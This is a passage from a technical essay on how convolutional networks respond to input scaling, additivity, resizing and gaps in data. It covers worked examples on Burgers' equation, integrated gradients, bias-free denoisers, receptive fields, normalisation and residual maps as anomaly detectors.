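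Multiplying an image by 1000 should make the elliptic network's predicted sources 1000 times as large, while the residual map should stay near zero relative to the image. A network that saturated would get the sources wrong and fail this test, but passing it is no evidence that the network has been trained.

A network can solve a linear equation accurately at one amplitude and still fail to scale its output in proportion to its input. In *Generalizability of local neural operator*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the linear Lamé–Navier equation to predict how an elastic solid moves from one moment to the next. On new examples at the training amplitude, its average error was about 0.5% of the largest value in the field. They also tested sixteen amplitudes, dividing each error by the amplitude to make the results comparable. The error was smallest around the training amplitude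 and grew in both directions. For very weak and very strong inputs, the predicted fields were flatter than the true ones, as if the motion were losing energy. At ten times the training amplitude, the prediction diverged. The network had learned to imitate the equation only over a limited range of amplitudes, and scaling the inputs was a good way to find its limits.

Linearity requires additivity as well as scaling, meaning that the response to the sum of two inputs must equal the sum of the separate responses. *A Boundary Integral-based Neural Operator for Mesh Deformation* (2026) tests each property separately on a network that predicts how a computational grid deforms around a moving aerofoil. The additivity test uses a 20-degree rotation and a small shift as its two inputs.

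Additivity is a more demanding test than scaling for a bias-free ReLU network, because the architecture guarantees scaling but not additivity. For example, ReLU maps 1 to 1 and −1 to 0, so the outputs add up to 1, but it maps the sum of the inputs, 0, to 0. If such a network is additive on realistic inputs, this must be due to its weights. In a tanh network with small pre-activations, however, additivity is as easy to satisfy as scaling.

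### When it is not

Burgers' equation, a simple model of a wave that steepens as it moves, is

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0.

Here u is also the speed at which the wave travels, so taller parts move faster. Multiplying a solution by a multiplies the first term by a and the second by a². Since the original terms cancel, what remains is

a(a − 1) u ∂u/∂x,

which is zero only where u is zero or flat, unless a is 0 or 1. For example, u = x/(1 + t) is a solution. At x = 1 and t = 0, its two terms are −1 and 1. Doubling u changes them to −2 and 4, leaving a residual of 2. Multiplying u by 1000 changes them to −1000 and 1,000,000, leaving 999,000.

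A residual map that stayed near zero after this multiplication would be evidence that the network had not learned Burgers' equation. The scaled image shows a wave 1000 times as tall travelling at its old speed, which the equation does not allow, so the residual should no longer be near zero. A map near zero could mean that the network had learned a linear rule that happened to fit its training data, or that its units had saturated. A map that grew by a factor of exactly 1000 would also be wrong, because the equation's two terms have to grow by different factors.

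Solutions of Burgers' equation can be rescaled, but this changes the grid along with the values. *Lie Point Symmetry and Physics Informed Networks* (Akhound-Sadegh, Perreault-Levasseur and colleagues, 2023) lists the transformations that turn solutions into solutions for the version with viscosity, which adds a diffusion term. The only one that rescales u also rescales position and time. According to *Self-Supervised Learning with Lie Symmetries for Partial Differential Equations* (2023), dividing u by some factor requires multiplying distances by that factor and times by its square. To double u, then, an experimenter would have to halve all distances and quarter all times. The residual map should stay near zero only if the experimenter combines input scaling with this resizing.

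Li, Ye and colleagues also trained a network on the viscous equation and tested it at amplitudes from 0.25 to 1.7 times that of the training data. They computed new reference solutions for each amplitude, which is necessary here because scaling the old ones would give the wrong answer. The error relative to amplitude rose as the amplitude increased, which they attribute to the sharper edges that faster flows produce.

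The coupled network of Singh and colleagues contains a non-linear term of the same kind, ∂(uv)/∂x, which it computes from the product of two maps. If both inputs are multiplied by a constant a and tanh stays nearly linear, this product grows by a factor of a², while the term for the change of v over time grows only by a factor of a. When a is 1000, the product grows a millionfold and the time term a thousandfold.

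The network receives u and v as separate channels, so an experimenter could also scale only one of them. The equation gives a different prediction for each case.

| Channels doubled | Change over time of v | Product term | Residual map for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| v only | 2 times | 2 times | Stays near zero |
| u only | Unchanged | 2 times | Moves away from zero |
| Both | 2 times | 4 times | Moves away from zero |

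We would learn much more from these three tests than from multiplying an elliptic image by 1000. With random weights, each first-layer map would mix u and v, so doubling v alone would usually disturb the balance differently. In the published kernels, the weights that would mix them are zero, so the prediction in the first row should hold. A multiplier of 2 is large enough to distinguish the predictions and usually small enough to keep the units out of saturation.

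## What have scaling tests found in image networks?

The architecture of most image classifiers doesn't determine how they respond to input scaling, so researchers have to measure it. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) reports the best-known measurement. As photographs were gradually brightened from black, a classifier's response levelled off long before full brightness.

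### Dimming a photograph

Sundararajan and colleagues tested Inception, a 22-layer network with the GoogLeNet architecture that sorts photographs into 1000 classes. They took thirty random photographs and multiplied every pixel value by a constant a, which they raised from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). At each step they recorded the softmax score of the class that Inception had chosen for the original. The score flattened for all thirty photographs, for most of them at about a = 0.2, so most of them scored almost as well at a fifth of their normal brightness as at full brightness.

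The curves flattened even for photographs whose final score was well below 1, and the class scores before softmax flattened too, so softmax's upper limit of 1 doesn't fully explain the flattening.

Activations inside the network behaved similarly. For several intermediate layers, the researchers compared the activations for each dimmed photograph with those for the original. They used Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the activations, and cosine distance, which depends only on their proportions. Both distances leveled off as the scaling factor a increased. In the deepest Inception layer, mixed5b, which has 50,176 activations, the cosine distance was below 0.01 whenever a was above 0.6.

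That last figure is weaker evidence of saturation than it looks, because cosine distance ignores changes that scale all the activations equally. Suppose a layer is homogeneous, meaning that its activations scale in proportion to brightness, and has activations of 3 and 4 at full brightness. At half brightness they are 1.5 and 2, so the cosine distance is zero. The Euclidean distance is 2.5, and it would fall linearly to zero as the brightness rose to full. The Euclidean curves for Inception levelled off instead, which is better evidence that the activations had nearly stopped changing.

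The point of saturation varied between networks. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target, the score flattened only when a was between 0.9 and 1. In a language model, the researchers scaled the vectors representing the ten preceding words, and the score for the next word usually fluctuated until the vectors were near full strength. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found an early plateau in a newer classifier, Inception-v3. As a sample photograph faded in from grey, most of the rise in its class score came in the first third of the range.

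Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that training causes the plateau. They thought a network responds strongly to important features early in training, then saturates once it has learned them so well that the photograph is far from the boundary between classes. They published curves only for trained networks, so this remained a hypothesis.

### From dimming to integrated gradients

A common way to explain a classification is to compute the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel. Saturation makes this method less reliable, because small changes to a pixel then have almost no effect on the score, even if the classification depends on that pixel. For a photograph of a camera, the largest gradients were mostly outside the camera, in areas that the researchers could black out without lowering the score. In dimmed versions of the photograph, the gradients were much larger, and the largest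 were on the camera.

This suggested combining the gradients from the whole range of brightness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the integrated gradient of input value i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] da.

F is the network's score for a class, x is the photograph, and x′ is a baseline that represents the absence of information, usually a black image. With a black baseline, x′ + a(x − x′) is ax, the dimmed photograph from the scaling test. The integral averages the gradient over all levels of brightness, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photograph and its value in the baseline.

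Their smallest example has one input and one ReLU: F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, which would suggest that the input doesn't matter. But between 0 and 2 the gradient averages 0.5, because it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full rise in the output.

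Even with many inputs, the integrated gradients always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradients. This can make a difference, as with the language model from the scaling test, which assigned the word "than" a score of 0.5307 when given "the shareholders claimed more".

| Preceding word | Gradient | Integrated gradient |
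|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0007 | −0.1814 |
| shareholders | −0.0021 | −0.1363 |
| claimed | 0.0054 | 0.1890 |
| more | −0.0009 | 0.6609 |

The integrated gradients add up to 0.5322, close to the score, and "more" receives by far the largest share. The ordinary gradient for "more" is slightly negative.

Integrated gradients can also be computed for the units inside a network, so the method can be applied to activation maps. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) calls the result conductance. In its example, a hidden unit y equals 2x and the output is the smaller of y and 1. (The paper prints "max", but its numbers require "min".) When x is 1, y is 2 and the output is capped at 1, so the gradient with respect to y is zero. But the output rises by 1 along the path from x = 0 to x = 1, and conductance attributes all of that rise to y.

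Researchers still disagree about which path to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that uniform scaling may pass through images on which a network behaves erratically, and that long stretches where the output barely changes can obscure the attributions of important features. One alternative starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces an image's dominant structure before its fine detail, and reports less noisy attribution maps than earlier methods.

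*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight path but averages over many baselines along it, which is equivalent to giving more weight to gradients near full brightness. The attributions then add up to the final score minus the average score along the path. This could be a poor choice for a network like Inception. If a score rose steadily to 1 by a = 0.2 and then stayed there, the average over evenly spread baselines would be 0.9, so the attributions would add up to only 0.1, compared with 1 for ordinary integrated gradients.

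### Classifiers without biases

In a homogeneous network, all this averaging is unnecessary. Differentiating both sides of f(ax) = a f(x) with respect to xᵢ, and then dividing by a, shows that the gradient at the dimmed photograph ax is the same as at x. The average over the path is therefore just the gradient at the original photograph. With a baseline of zero,

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ,

which people in the field call "input times gradient". Hesse and colleagues proved this and compared the two attributions in three classifiers, each trained once with biases and once without. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs whose correct class is among the network's five highest scores.

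| Network | Biases | Top-5 accuracy | Difference between the two attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | 79.21% | 79.0% |
| AlexNet | No | 78.54% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 90.44% | 97.8% |
| VGG16 | No | 90.25% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | Yes | 92.56% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-50 variant | No | 91.12% | 0.0% |

The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating the integral. Computing one gradient instead of the 128 or so that the researchers otherwise needed saves time.

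The bias-free networks lost little accuracy. Before softmax, the class score of a bias-free ReLU network must rise in a straight line as a photograph brightens from zero, so it can't level off as Inception's does. Two networks can therefore classify photographs almost equally well but respond to scaling very differently, which makes the shape of the curve weak evidence of what a classifier has learned to recognise.

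Hesse and colleagues also reduced the contrast of ImageNet's validation photographs by multiplying them by constants below 1. Ordinary AlexNet's accuracy fell sharply, while the bias-free version's stayed the same. The bias-free result was guaranteed, because multiplying every class score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so only the drop in ordinary AlexNet was a real finding. That drop doesn't necessarily conflict with Inception's tolerance of dimming, because the networks differ and zero may represent a different colour in each test. Hesse and colleagues describe scaling photographs after normalisation, which usually places zero at an average colour. A photograph scaled this way fades to grey, while those in the Inception test faded to black.

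### Denoisers that failed on unfamiliar noise

The effect of scaling an input is easier to interpret when the correct output is known. A denoiser estimates a clean photograph from a noisy one, and dimming the noisy photograph should give the same estimate, only dimmer. Mohan and colleagues began studying this property because denoisers performed badly at noise levels outside their training range.

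They trained four kinds of convolutional network on photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255 and added random noise, whose standard deviation σ measures its typical size. To find the cause of the failures, they used the fact that each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. For a particular noisy photograph y, the whole network therefore reduces to

f(y) = A_y y + b_y.

The matrix A_y contains the weights that the network applies to the pixels, and b_y, the net bias, is the combined effect of all the additive constants. Both depend on which ReLUs are active.

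Within the training range, the net bias was small and most of the output came from the weights. In networks trained only up to σ = 30 or 55, the net bias grew very rapidly at higher noise levels, and the networks removed much less noise than the photographs contained. A network trained up to σ = 100 did not have this problem.

Removing every additive constant (bias) from a denoising network let it handle noise much stronger than it was trained on. After training only on noise up to σ = 10, the bias-free network performed about as well at σ = 90 as the best methods of the time, while the ordinary version did poorly. The same was true of all four kinds of network tested.

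Homogeneity explains only part of this success, because adding noise is not the same as scaling the input. Multiplying a noisy photograph by 9 raises the noise from σ = 10 to σ = 90, but it also makes the photograph's contrast nine times as strong. A bias-free network therefore treats a normal photograph with σ = 90 like one with a ninth of the contrast and σ = 10, apart from the size of the output. It still has to recover that faint picture from the noise, which a network with random weights could not do, so it must have learned this ability in training.

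The matrix A_y gives some idea of what the networks learned. Each output pixel was a weighted average of input pixels, with weights that added up to 1. As the noise increased, the averages covered larger areas but still followed the boundaries between regions of the photograph. A bias-free architecture makes these weights easy to extract because it leaves no constant term, but it doesn't make them follow edges.

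A more recent paper, *Learning to reconstruct from saturated data* (2026), trains networks to restore audio and images whose strongest values have been cut off at a limit. One figure compares a signal with a copy at a tenth of its strength. A network with biases failed on the weaker copy because it had learned part of the reconstruction as a constant, which did not shrink with the signal. A test at the usual strength would have missed this fault. Removing the biases improved the result.

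*Net2Net* (2025) uses a less demanding test to check the homogeneity of DRUNet, a bias-free denoiser. It compares the output for (1 + ε)x with 1 + ε times the output for x. Their average structural similarity is 0.9986, where 1 means identical. The notation suggests a multiplier close to 1. If so, many networks with biases would also score well, because making an input slightly brighter usually changes the output only slightly. A network is less likely to pass by accident with the wider range of multipliers that Markou used. Markou also recommends checking homogeneity in each newly trained network.

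Even a perfectly homogeneous denoiser can perform poorly on ordinary photographs. *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance* explains that camera sensor noise varies across the image, so no single multiplier can convert it to the uniform noise used in training.

### Changing the size of the image

Resizing a photograph changes which pixels lie under each kernel, so homogeneity can't be used to predict the result. Zeiler and Fergus resized five photographs by varying amounts and measured the distance between the activations for the original and resized versions. Small changes in size had a large effect in layer 1 and a milder effect in layer 7, where it grew roughly in proportion to the change.

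Activations in different layers can have very different typical sizes, so comparing layers requires a common unit. In *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) divide the squared change in a layer's activations by the typical squared distance between the activations of two unrelated images in that layer. They apply this measure to small, smooth deformations, which slightly shift, stretch and rotate parts of an image. In trained networks, sensitivity to these deformations falls from layer to layer, while sensitivity to random noise rises. The fall does not occur before training, so it is much better evidence of learning than a change in a single map.

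Tomasini and colleagues trace the effects partly to filters that average neighbouring values. Averaging blurs exact positions, so a small shift matters less. It should also cancel positive and negative noise, but ReLU has already removed the negative part, so the positive part accumulates. To test whether averaging explained everything, they randomly rewired the connections between channels without altering the individual filters. Only part of the fall in sensitivity relative to noise survived, so the networks also relied on particular combinations of channels.

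A network that becomes less sensitive to size may still carry information about it. In *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020) looked for a direction in the activations of Inception-v3 that corresponds to increasing object size. If one exists, enlarging an object should change the activations by a multiple of a fixed vector v.

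The researchers averaged each of 1280 maps in a late layer, mixed8, to a single number and trained a linear formula to predict an object's size relative to the photograph from these numbers. They trained it on 220 photographs in which albatrosses naturally appeared at different sizes. They avoided artificially resized copies because resizing leaves traces in an image that can show up in the maps. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average size in the test set.

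| Test photographs | R² with all 1280 maps | R² with about 3% of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Other albatrosses | 0.843 | 0.839 |
| Kites (birds) | 0.672 | 0.745 |
| Racing cars | 0.086 | 0.560 |

When the formula could use all the maps, it fitted albatrosses too closely to work for cars. A penalty that limited it to about 40 maps made it much more general. A large object can also raise a map's average just by filling more of it, but Andrearczyk and colleagues argue that this could not explain the result for cars, because different objects activate different units.

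The evidence for a single direction is weaker. Predicting size from the maps requires only that they contain information about size, so it doesn't show that enlarging an object moves the activations only along v. The fitted direction was also unstable. Even two formulas trained on albatrosses and restricted to a few maps had directions 46 degrees apart on average. For albatrosses and cars the angle was 77 degrees, compared with about 90 for unrelated directions.

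Some designers build the response to resizing into the network instead of looking for it afterwards. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) build every filter from smooth, bell-shaped functions and their derivatives. The network has several copies of the same layers, which share weights but use filters of different widths. When an object doubles in size, the copy with filters twice as wide gives the same response that the narrower copy gave before, spread over twice the width and height. A final step combines the copies' outputs into one classification.

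These networks were trained on photographs at one size and tested at sizes from half to double. At the training size, accuracy was between 88.2% and 89.5%. At double size, two of the three ways of combining the copies lost no accuracy, and the third lost only a little. At half size, accuracy fell by 9 to 11.5 percentage points, probably in part because small images contain too few pixels for the continuous theory to hold.

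Perzanowski and Lindeberg also show activation maps for five correctly classified photographs. The bright regions are larger in the copies with wider filters. The network's design mathematically guarantees this for any choice of weights, so it is not evidence of learning. Training determines what the regions mark, such as a car's wheels or a dog's head.

### Several changes at once

All these tests vary one thing at a time, whereas a real photograph may be dark, blurred and tilted at once. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) applies many changes together to the inputs of AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, then calculates how much of the variance of each activation is due to each change. The changes include brightness, contrast, hue, blur, rotation and erasing a rectangle. Of these, brightness is the closest to input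 scaling.

For example, a hypothetical unit might have the activation 2b + h + bh, where b is brightness and h is hue, each set to −1 or 1 at random. The three terms contribute 4, 1 and 1 to a total variance of 6. The last term is a joint effect because it depends on both brightness and hue, and the available measures differ in how they treat it.

| Measure | Brightness | Hue | Treatment of the joint effect |
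|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 4/6 = 0.67 | 1/6 = 0.17 | Left out |
| Total Sobol index | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/6 = 0.33 | Counted in full for both |
| Shapley value, as a share | 4.5/6 = 0.75 | 1.5/6 = 0.25 | Split equally |

Shapley values always add up to the total variance, and they remain valid when the changes are not independent. All three measures give shares of a unit's variance, so brightness can account for most of the variation in a unit whose activation hardly varies. Kharyuk and colleagues found no connection between the units most sensitive to a single change and those that varied most.

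The class of the photograph generally explained more of the variance in deeper layers, and the image changes explained less. This fits the idea that the networks gradually discard changes irrelevant to the class. But some deep units remained sensitive to simple changes such as removing the colour, and this sensitivity sometimes increased with depth.

The researchers then tested whether the activations identified by the measures affect the output. They built masks from the sensitivity values and used them to weaken, remove or amplify activations while the network was running. If a mask identifies activations sensitive to blur, applying it should affect accuracy on blurred photographs differently from accuracy on unaltered ones, and a mask for another change should make less of a difference.

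The results were mixed. Shapley values and first-order indices showed the expected pattern in many cases for blur, greyscale, erasing and hue, but not for horizontal flips. Brightness was often distinguishable from other changes, though not from saturation. Total indices mostly failed to separate the changes. Kharyuk and colleagues acknowledge that overall accuracy is a coarse measure, especially for ResNet18, which was the most robust to the damage.

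They had more specific success with AlexNet. They analyzed its final layer and found that "screen", "television" and "monitor" were among the five classes most sensitive to erasing a rectangle. All three objects resemble a filled rectangle. They then amplified the internal activations sensitive to erasing and compared AlexNet's top five predictions with those five classes. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical lists), the average overlap was 0.067 when they amplified the most sensitive half of the activations and 0.137 when they amplified only the top tenth. For most other combinations of network and image change, the average was below 0.01.

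## What does a gap in the data do to an activation map?

A gap in the data changes only some of the input values, while input scaling changes them all. A researcher can therefore check whether the activation map responds in the same place as the gap. In a small convolutional network it almost always does, whatever the network has learned.

### Deleting values under one kernel

A single convolution without a non-linear function computes only weighted sums, so its map for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their maps. A grid with a gap is the original grid plus a correction, which equals the fill value minus the deleted value inside the gap and zero everywhere else. It follows that

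change in the map = kernel applied to (fill values − deleted values).

Filling the gap with zeros changes the activation map by minus the kernel applied to the deleted values. A bias does not affect this change, because it adds the same amount to the maps with and without the gap.

The activation map does not change at all where the kernel doesn't overlap the gap. Where it does overlap, the map changes unless the weights on the deleted values are zero or the products cancel. If only one value is missing and it differs from the fill value, any kernel with at least one non-zero weight changes the map, even a kernel of random numbers. ReLU or tanh can hide some of these changes but can't move them, because both functions act on each position separately.

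### A gap in a 4×4 grid

The hyperbolic kernel of Singh and colleagues, whose rows are (0, −1) and (−1, 2), is small enough to work through by hand. Let u[x][t] be the value at position x and time t. The first row is 1 at all times, the other rows start at 0, and each remaining value is the mean of the values above it and to its left.

| | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
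| x = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| x = 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| x = 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |

At each position, the kernel computes

r[x][t] = 2u[x][t] − u[x−1][t] − u[x][t−1].

Each interior value is the mean of the two neighbours that the kernel subtracts, so the residual map is zero everywhere. Deleting data and filling the gap with zeros gives the following maps, where the three numbers in each cell are for t = 1, 2 and 3.

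| Row of the map | Complete grid | u[1][2] deleted | Row x = 1 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1.5, 0.75 | −1, −1, −1 |
| x = 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 |
| x = 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The single missing value, 0.75, had a weight of 2 at one position of the kernel and −1 at two others, so losing it changes the map by −1.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Deleting the whole row produces a horizontal stripe, like the one Singh and colleagues reported. The lower line of the stripe reproduces the deleted values, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, because each had a weight of −1 on that line, where the map was previously zero.

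The size of the marks depends strongly on the fill value. If the experimenter replaces the missing 0.75 with the average of its four neighbours, 0.71875, the marks shrink to −0.0625, 0.03125 and 0.03125, a twenty-fourth of their former size. A fill value of 0.75 would leave no marks.

### How the mark widens

Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, use the term "projective field" for the set of units that one unit feeds into, the reverse of a receptive field. When a kernel k values wide moves one step at a time, each input value away from the edges can affect k neighbouring outputs along each dimension of the map. If the step, called the stride, is larger, each input value affects fewer outputs. With a 5×5 kernel and a stride of 2, an input value can affect 3×3, 3×2, 2×3 or 2×2 outputs, depending on its position. A single missing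 value can therefore change a larger area of the map in some places than in others.

For deeper maps, the calculation uses the receptive field r and the effective stride S, which is the distance in the input between the receptive fields of neighbouring map values. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive both from the kernel widths k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, … of the layers:

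r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

S = s₁s₂s₃…

A map value can change only if its receptive field overlaps the gap. Along one side of the map, a gap g values wide can therefore affect

(g + r − 1)/S

neighbouring values, rounded up or down depending on where the gap falls. If every stride is 1, each layer simply widens the mark by k − 1. The two 2×2 layers of the 2020 parabolic network can turn one missing row into a stripe three rows thick.

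In large classifiers, a single missing pixel can affect the whole activation map. The last map of VGG-16 has a receptive field 212 pixels wide and an effective stride of 32 pixels, so one missing pixel can affect six or seven values in each direction. For a standard photograph of 224×224 pixels, that map has 7×7 values, and a pixel at the centre can affect all of them. ResNet-50 has a receptive field of 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the photograph.

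Pooling layers have their own width and stride, like other layers, but they also change what remains of the mark. In the small example, the marks −1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 fit inside one 2×2 block whose fourth value is 0. Average pooling over that block gives 0, so the gap disappears from the next map. Max pooling keeps the largest value, 0.75, and loses the strongest mark, −1.5, because it is negative.

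The formula gives the maximum extent of the mark, but most of the change is usually near the middle. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain this by counting paths. A value at the centre of a receptive field can reach the output through many combinations of kernel positions, whereas a value at the corner has only one. With two equal weights per layer in one dimension, the numbers of paths are the binomial coefficients. After four layers they are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, and with more layers their distribution approaches a bell curve.

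For n layers with equal weights and kernels k values wide, the standard deviation of this curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). The table applies the formula to kernels three values wide.

| Layers | Full receptive field | Width holding about 95% of the influence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41 | 15 |
| 80 | 161 | 29 |

Quadrupling the depth almost quadruples the receptive field but only doubles the effective width. Luo and colleagues found nearly the same growth in experiments with random weights and ReLU. The influence of a missing value on the map follows the same curve, so the outer part of the mark it leaves is faint. How wide the mark looks depends on the smallest change the experimenter counts or the colour scale can show. Kernels that compute differences don't produce a smooth bump because their weights alternate in sign, as in the elliptic operator's −1, 2 and −1.

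Luo and colleagues observed that the effective receptive field of some deep networks starts small and grows during training. The width of the mark a gap leaves on an activation map could therefore contain information about training that the mark's location does not.

### When a gap affects the whole map

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers update every token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. Deleting one patch can therefore change every remaining token after a single layer, no matter how far apart the patches are.

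*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, measured how far across the image each of its parallel attention calculations drew information. In the lowest layers, some drew on most of the image, while others stayed close to their own patch. Designers can restore a limit on this range by restricting which tokens can interact. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) counted how many tokens drew on each patch in several architectures. In the standard transformer, all of them did, but in an architecture called Longformer, only nearby tokens did.

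A token's position is also a weaker guide to the content of its activations. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to vision transformers on the assumption that tokens keep their place in the image. Most of the heat maps seemed unrelated to the image. In a gap test, a bright token may similarly be some distance from the missing data.

Normalisation can spread the effect of a gap even in a purely convolutional network. Instance normalisation subtracts the mean of each map and divides by its standard deviation, computing both from the current image. Suppose a map has 100 values, half of them −1 and half 1, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If an extreme fill value turns one of the 1s into 101, the mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation about 10.1. After normalisation, the other values are about −0.2 and 0 instead of −1 and 1, although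 none of them was near the gap.

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) describes a similar effect in a network that generates images. The network's activation maps contained a strong local spike, which showed up in most of the images as a blob like a water droplet. The researchers suspected that the spike dominated the normalisation statistics and so controlled the strength of the signal elsewhere. When they removed the normalisation step, the blobs disappeared.

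Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, measured the effect of distant data directly. They work with microscope volumes that must be cut into overlapping tiles because they are too large to process at once. For each pair of overlapping tiles, they compared the two predictions for the shared region, using only positions whose convolutional receptive field lay fully inside both tiles. The data within each receptive field were therefore identical, and only the more distant data differed.

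The two predictions of a convolutional network matched exactly when its normalisation statistics were fixed after training, but not when it used instance normalisation. With instance normalisation, the typical mismatch between predicted cell boundaries was 0.05, 0.11 and 0.16 in three datasets, on a scale from 0 (identical regions) to 1 (no overlap). The predictions of a network with a transformer in its first half never matched exactly, because of attention, but the mismatch was almost unnoticeable with fixed statistics. Although the attention layers connected every patch to every other, only a few central patches had a large effect on the central output.

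To isolate the direct effect of a gap, an experimenter can freeze the normalisation statistics at their values for the complete image and compare the result with an ordinary run. Batch normalisation fixes its statistics only after training, so if the network were accidentally left in training mode during a test, the gap would change activations across the whole map. This follows from the receptive-field analysis by Araujo and colleagues.

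### Changes that leave no mark

A residual map shows only where the data violate the learned equation, and many serious faults don't violate it. If the 4×4 grid holds temperatures, an error that adds five degrees to every reading leaves the residual map at zero, because the kernel's weights sum to zero (2 × 5 − 5 − 5 = 0).

The same cancellation hides the inside of a wide gap. If a 10×10 block is missing from the middle of a larger image and the experimenter fills it with any constant, the kernel lies entirely inside the block at 81 positions of the map and gives zero there. The gap can show up at no more than 39 positions, all along its edges. The map would therefore show a thin outline rather than a solid patch, and the interior would look like good data. If a wide band were missing at all times, the map would show two separate lines.

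Filling the block with another solution of the same equation also leaves marks only at the border. One such solution is u = x − t, because the mean of (x − 1) − t and x − (t − 1) is x − t. With these values, the last two rows of the 4×4 grid become (2, 1, 0, −1) and (3, 2, 1, 0). The residual map is then −0.5, −1.75 and −2.875 along the row where the real and invented data meet, and zero along the next row, where all the data are invented.

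Even the border can disappear, for example if someone changes the first value of the bottom row from 0 to 1 and then calculates the rest of the row from the equation.

| Bottom row | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.5 |
| Replacement | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.625 |

Every value has changed, but the residual map is still exactly zero. The equation relates neighbouring values without fixing the starting values, so it can't determine which row is real. If software fills a gap in the data by solving the equation, the map will be zero there even if something happened that the equation doesn't describe, such as a leak.

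### One mark, several possible causes

Singh and colleagues asked, among other things, whether it is possible to "detect the nature" of missing observations or anomalies. A residual map can detect a departure from the equation and, in a shallow network, show roughly where it is, but it does not identify missing data as the cause.

If the sensor at x = 1 sticks at zero, it produces the same grid as deleting the row and filling it with zeros. The network receives the same input in both cases, so its activation maps must be identical. A sensor that always reads 0.2 too high also produces a horizontal stripe, with values of 0.2 along one row and −0.2 along the next.

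A residual map also shows the sources that would make the data correct. Suppose a real source of −1.5 acts at u[1][2] in the 4×4 grid. The value there falls from 0.75 to 0, as it did when we deleted the value. But the physical system responds to the source, so the later values also change, with u[1][3] becoming 0.5 and u[2][2] becoming 0.125. The new values obey the equation everywhere except at the source, so the map contains a single mark of −1.5.

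A missing reading gives three marks because the neighbouring readings still reflect the true value of 0.75. This pattern can help a researcher tell a lost reading from a single physical source, but only if other explanations can be ruled out. Three sources of −1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 in the right places would produce exactly the same grid as the missing reading. Such a coincidence may be unlikely, but the researcher needs knowledge of the physical system to judge that, because it can't be worked out from the map.

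Noise makes small marks hard to recognise. If every reading has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the residual map's errors have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1² + 1²) σ, or about 2.4σ. With σ = 0.1, the mark of −1.5 would be about six times the typical error, and the marks of 0.75 about three times. The −0.0625 left by the neighbour average would be too small to distinguish from the noise. A one-layer map of a 50×50 image has 2401 values. If the errors are normally distributed, six or seven of those values will exceed three standard deviations by chance, even when no data are missing.

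Judging a mark by eye is therefore risky. In *SWITi*, Carrara, Kukde and colleagues (2026) developed a test for a similar problem, visible seams between separately processed tiles. They compare the steps in pixel value across a seam with those in narrow strips beside it, which contain similar image content. They repeatedly shuffle the labels "seam" and "beside the seam" and count how often the shuffled labels give a difference as large as the real one. They shuffle blocks of neighbouring steps because nearby pixels are correlated, and shuffling steps individually would produce too many false detections.

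In one channel of a microscopy dataset, the test detected seams at the borders of 96.5% of tiles after ordinary stitching and 49.7% after the researchers' improved method. A similar test for a gap would compare the activation map along the gap's edge with the map nearby. It could show that a stripe is larger than ordinary variation, but not what caused it.

### Residuals in engineering

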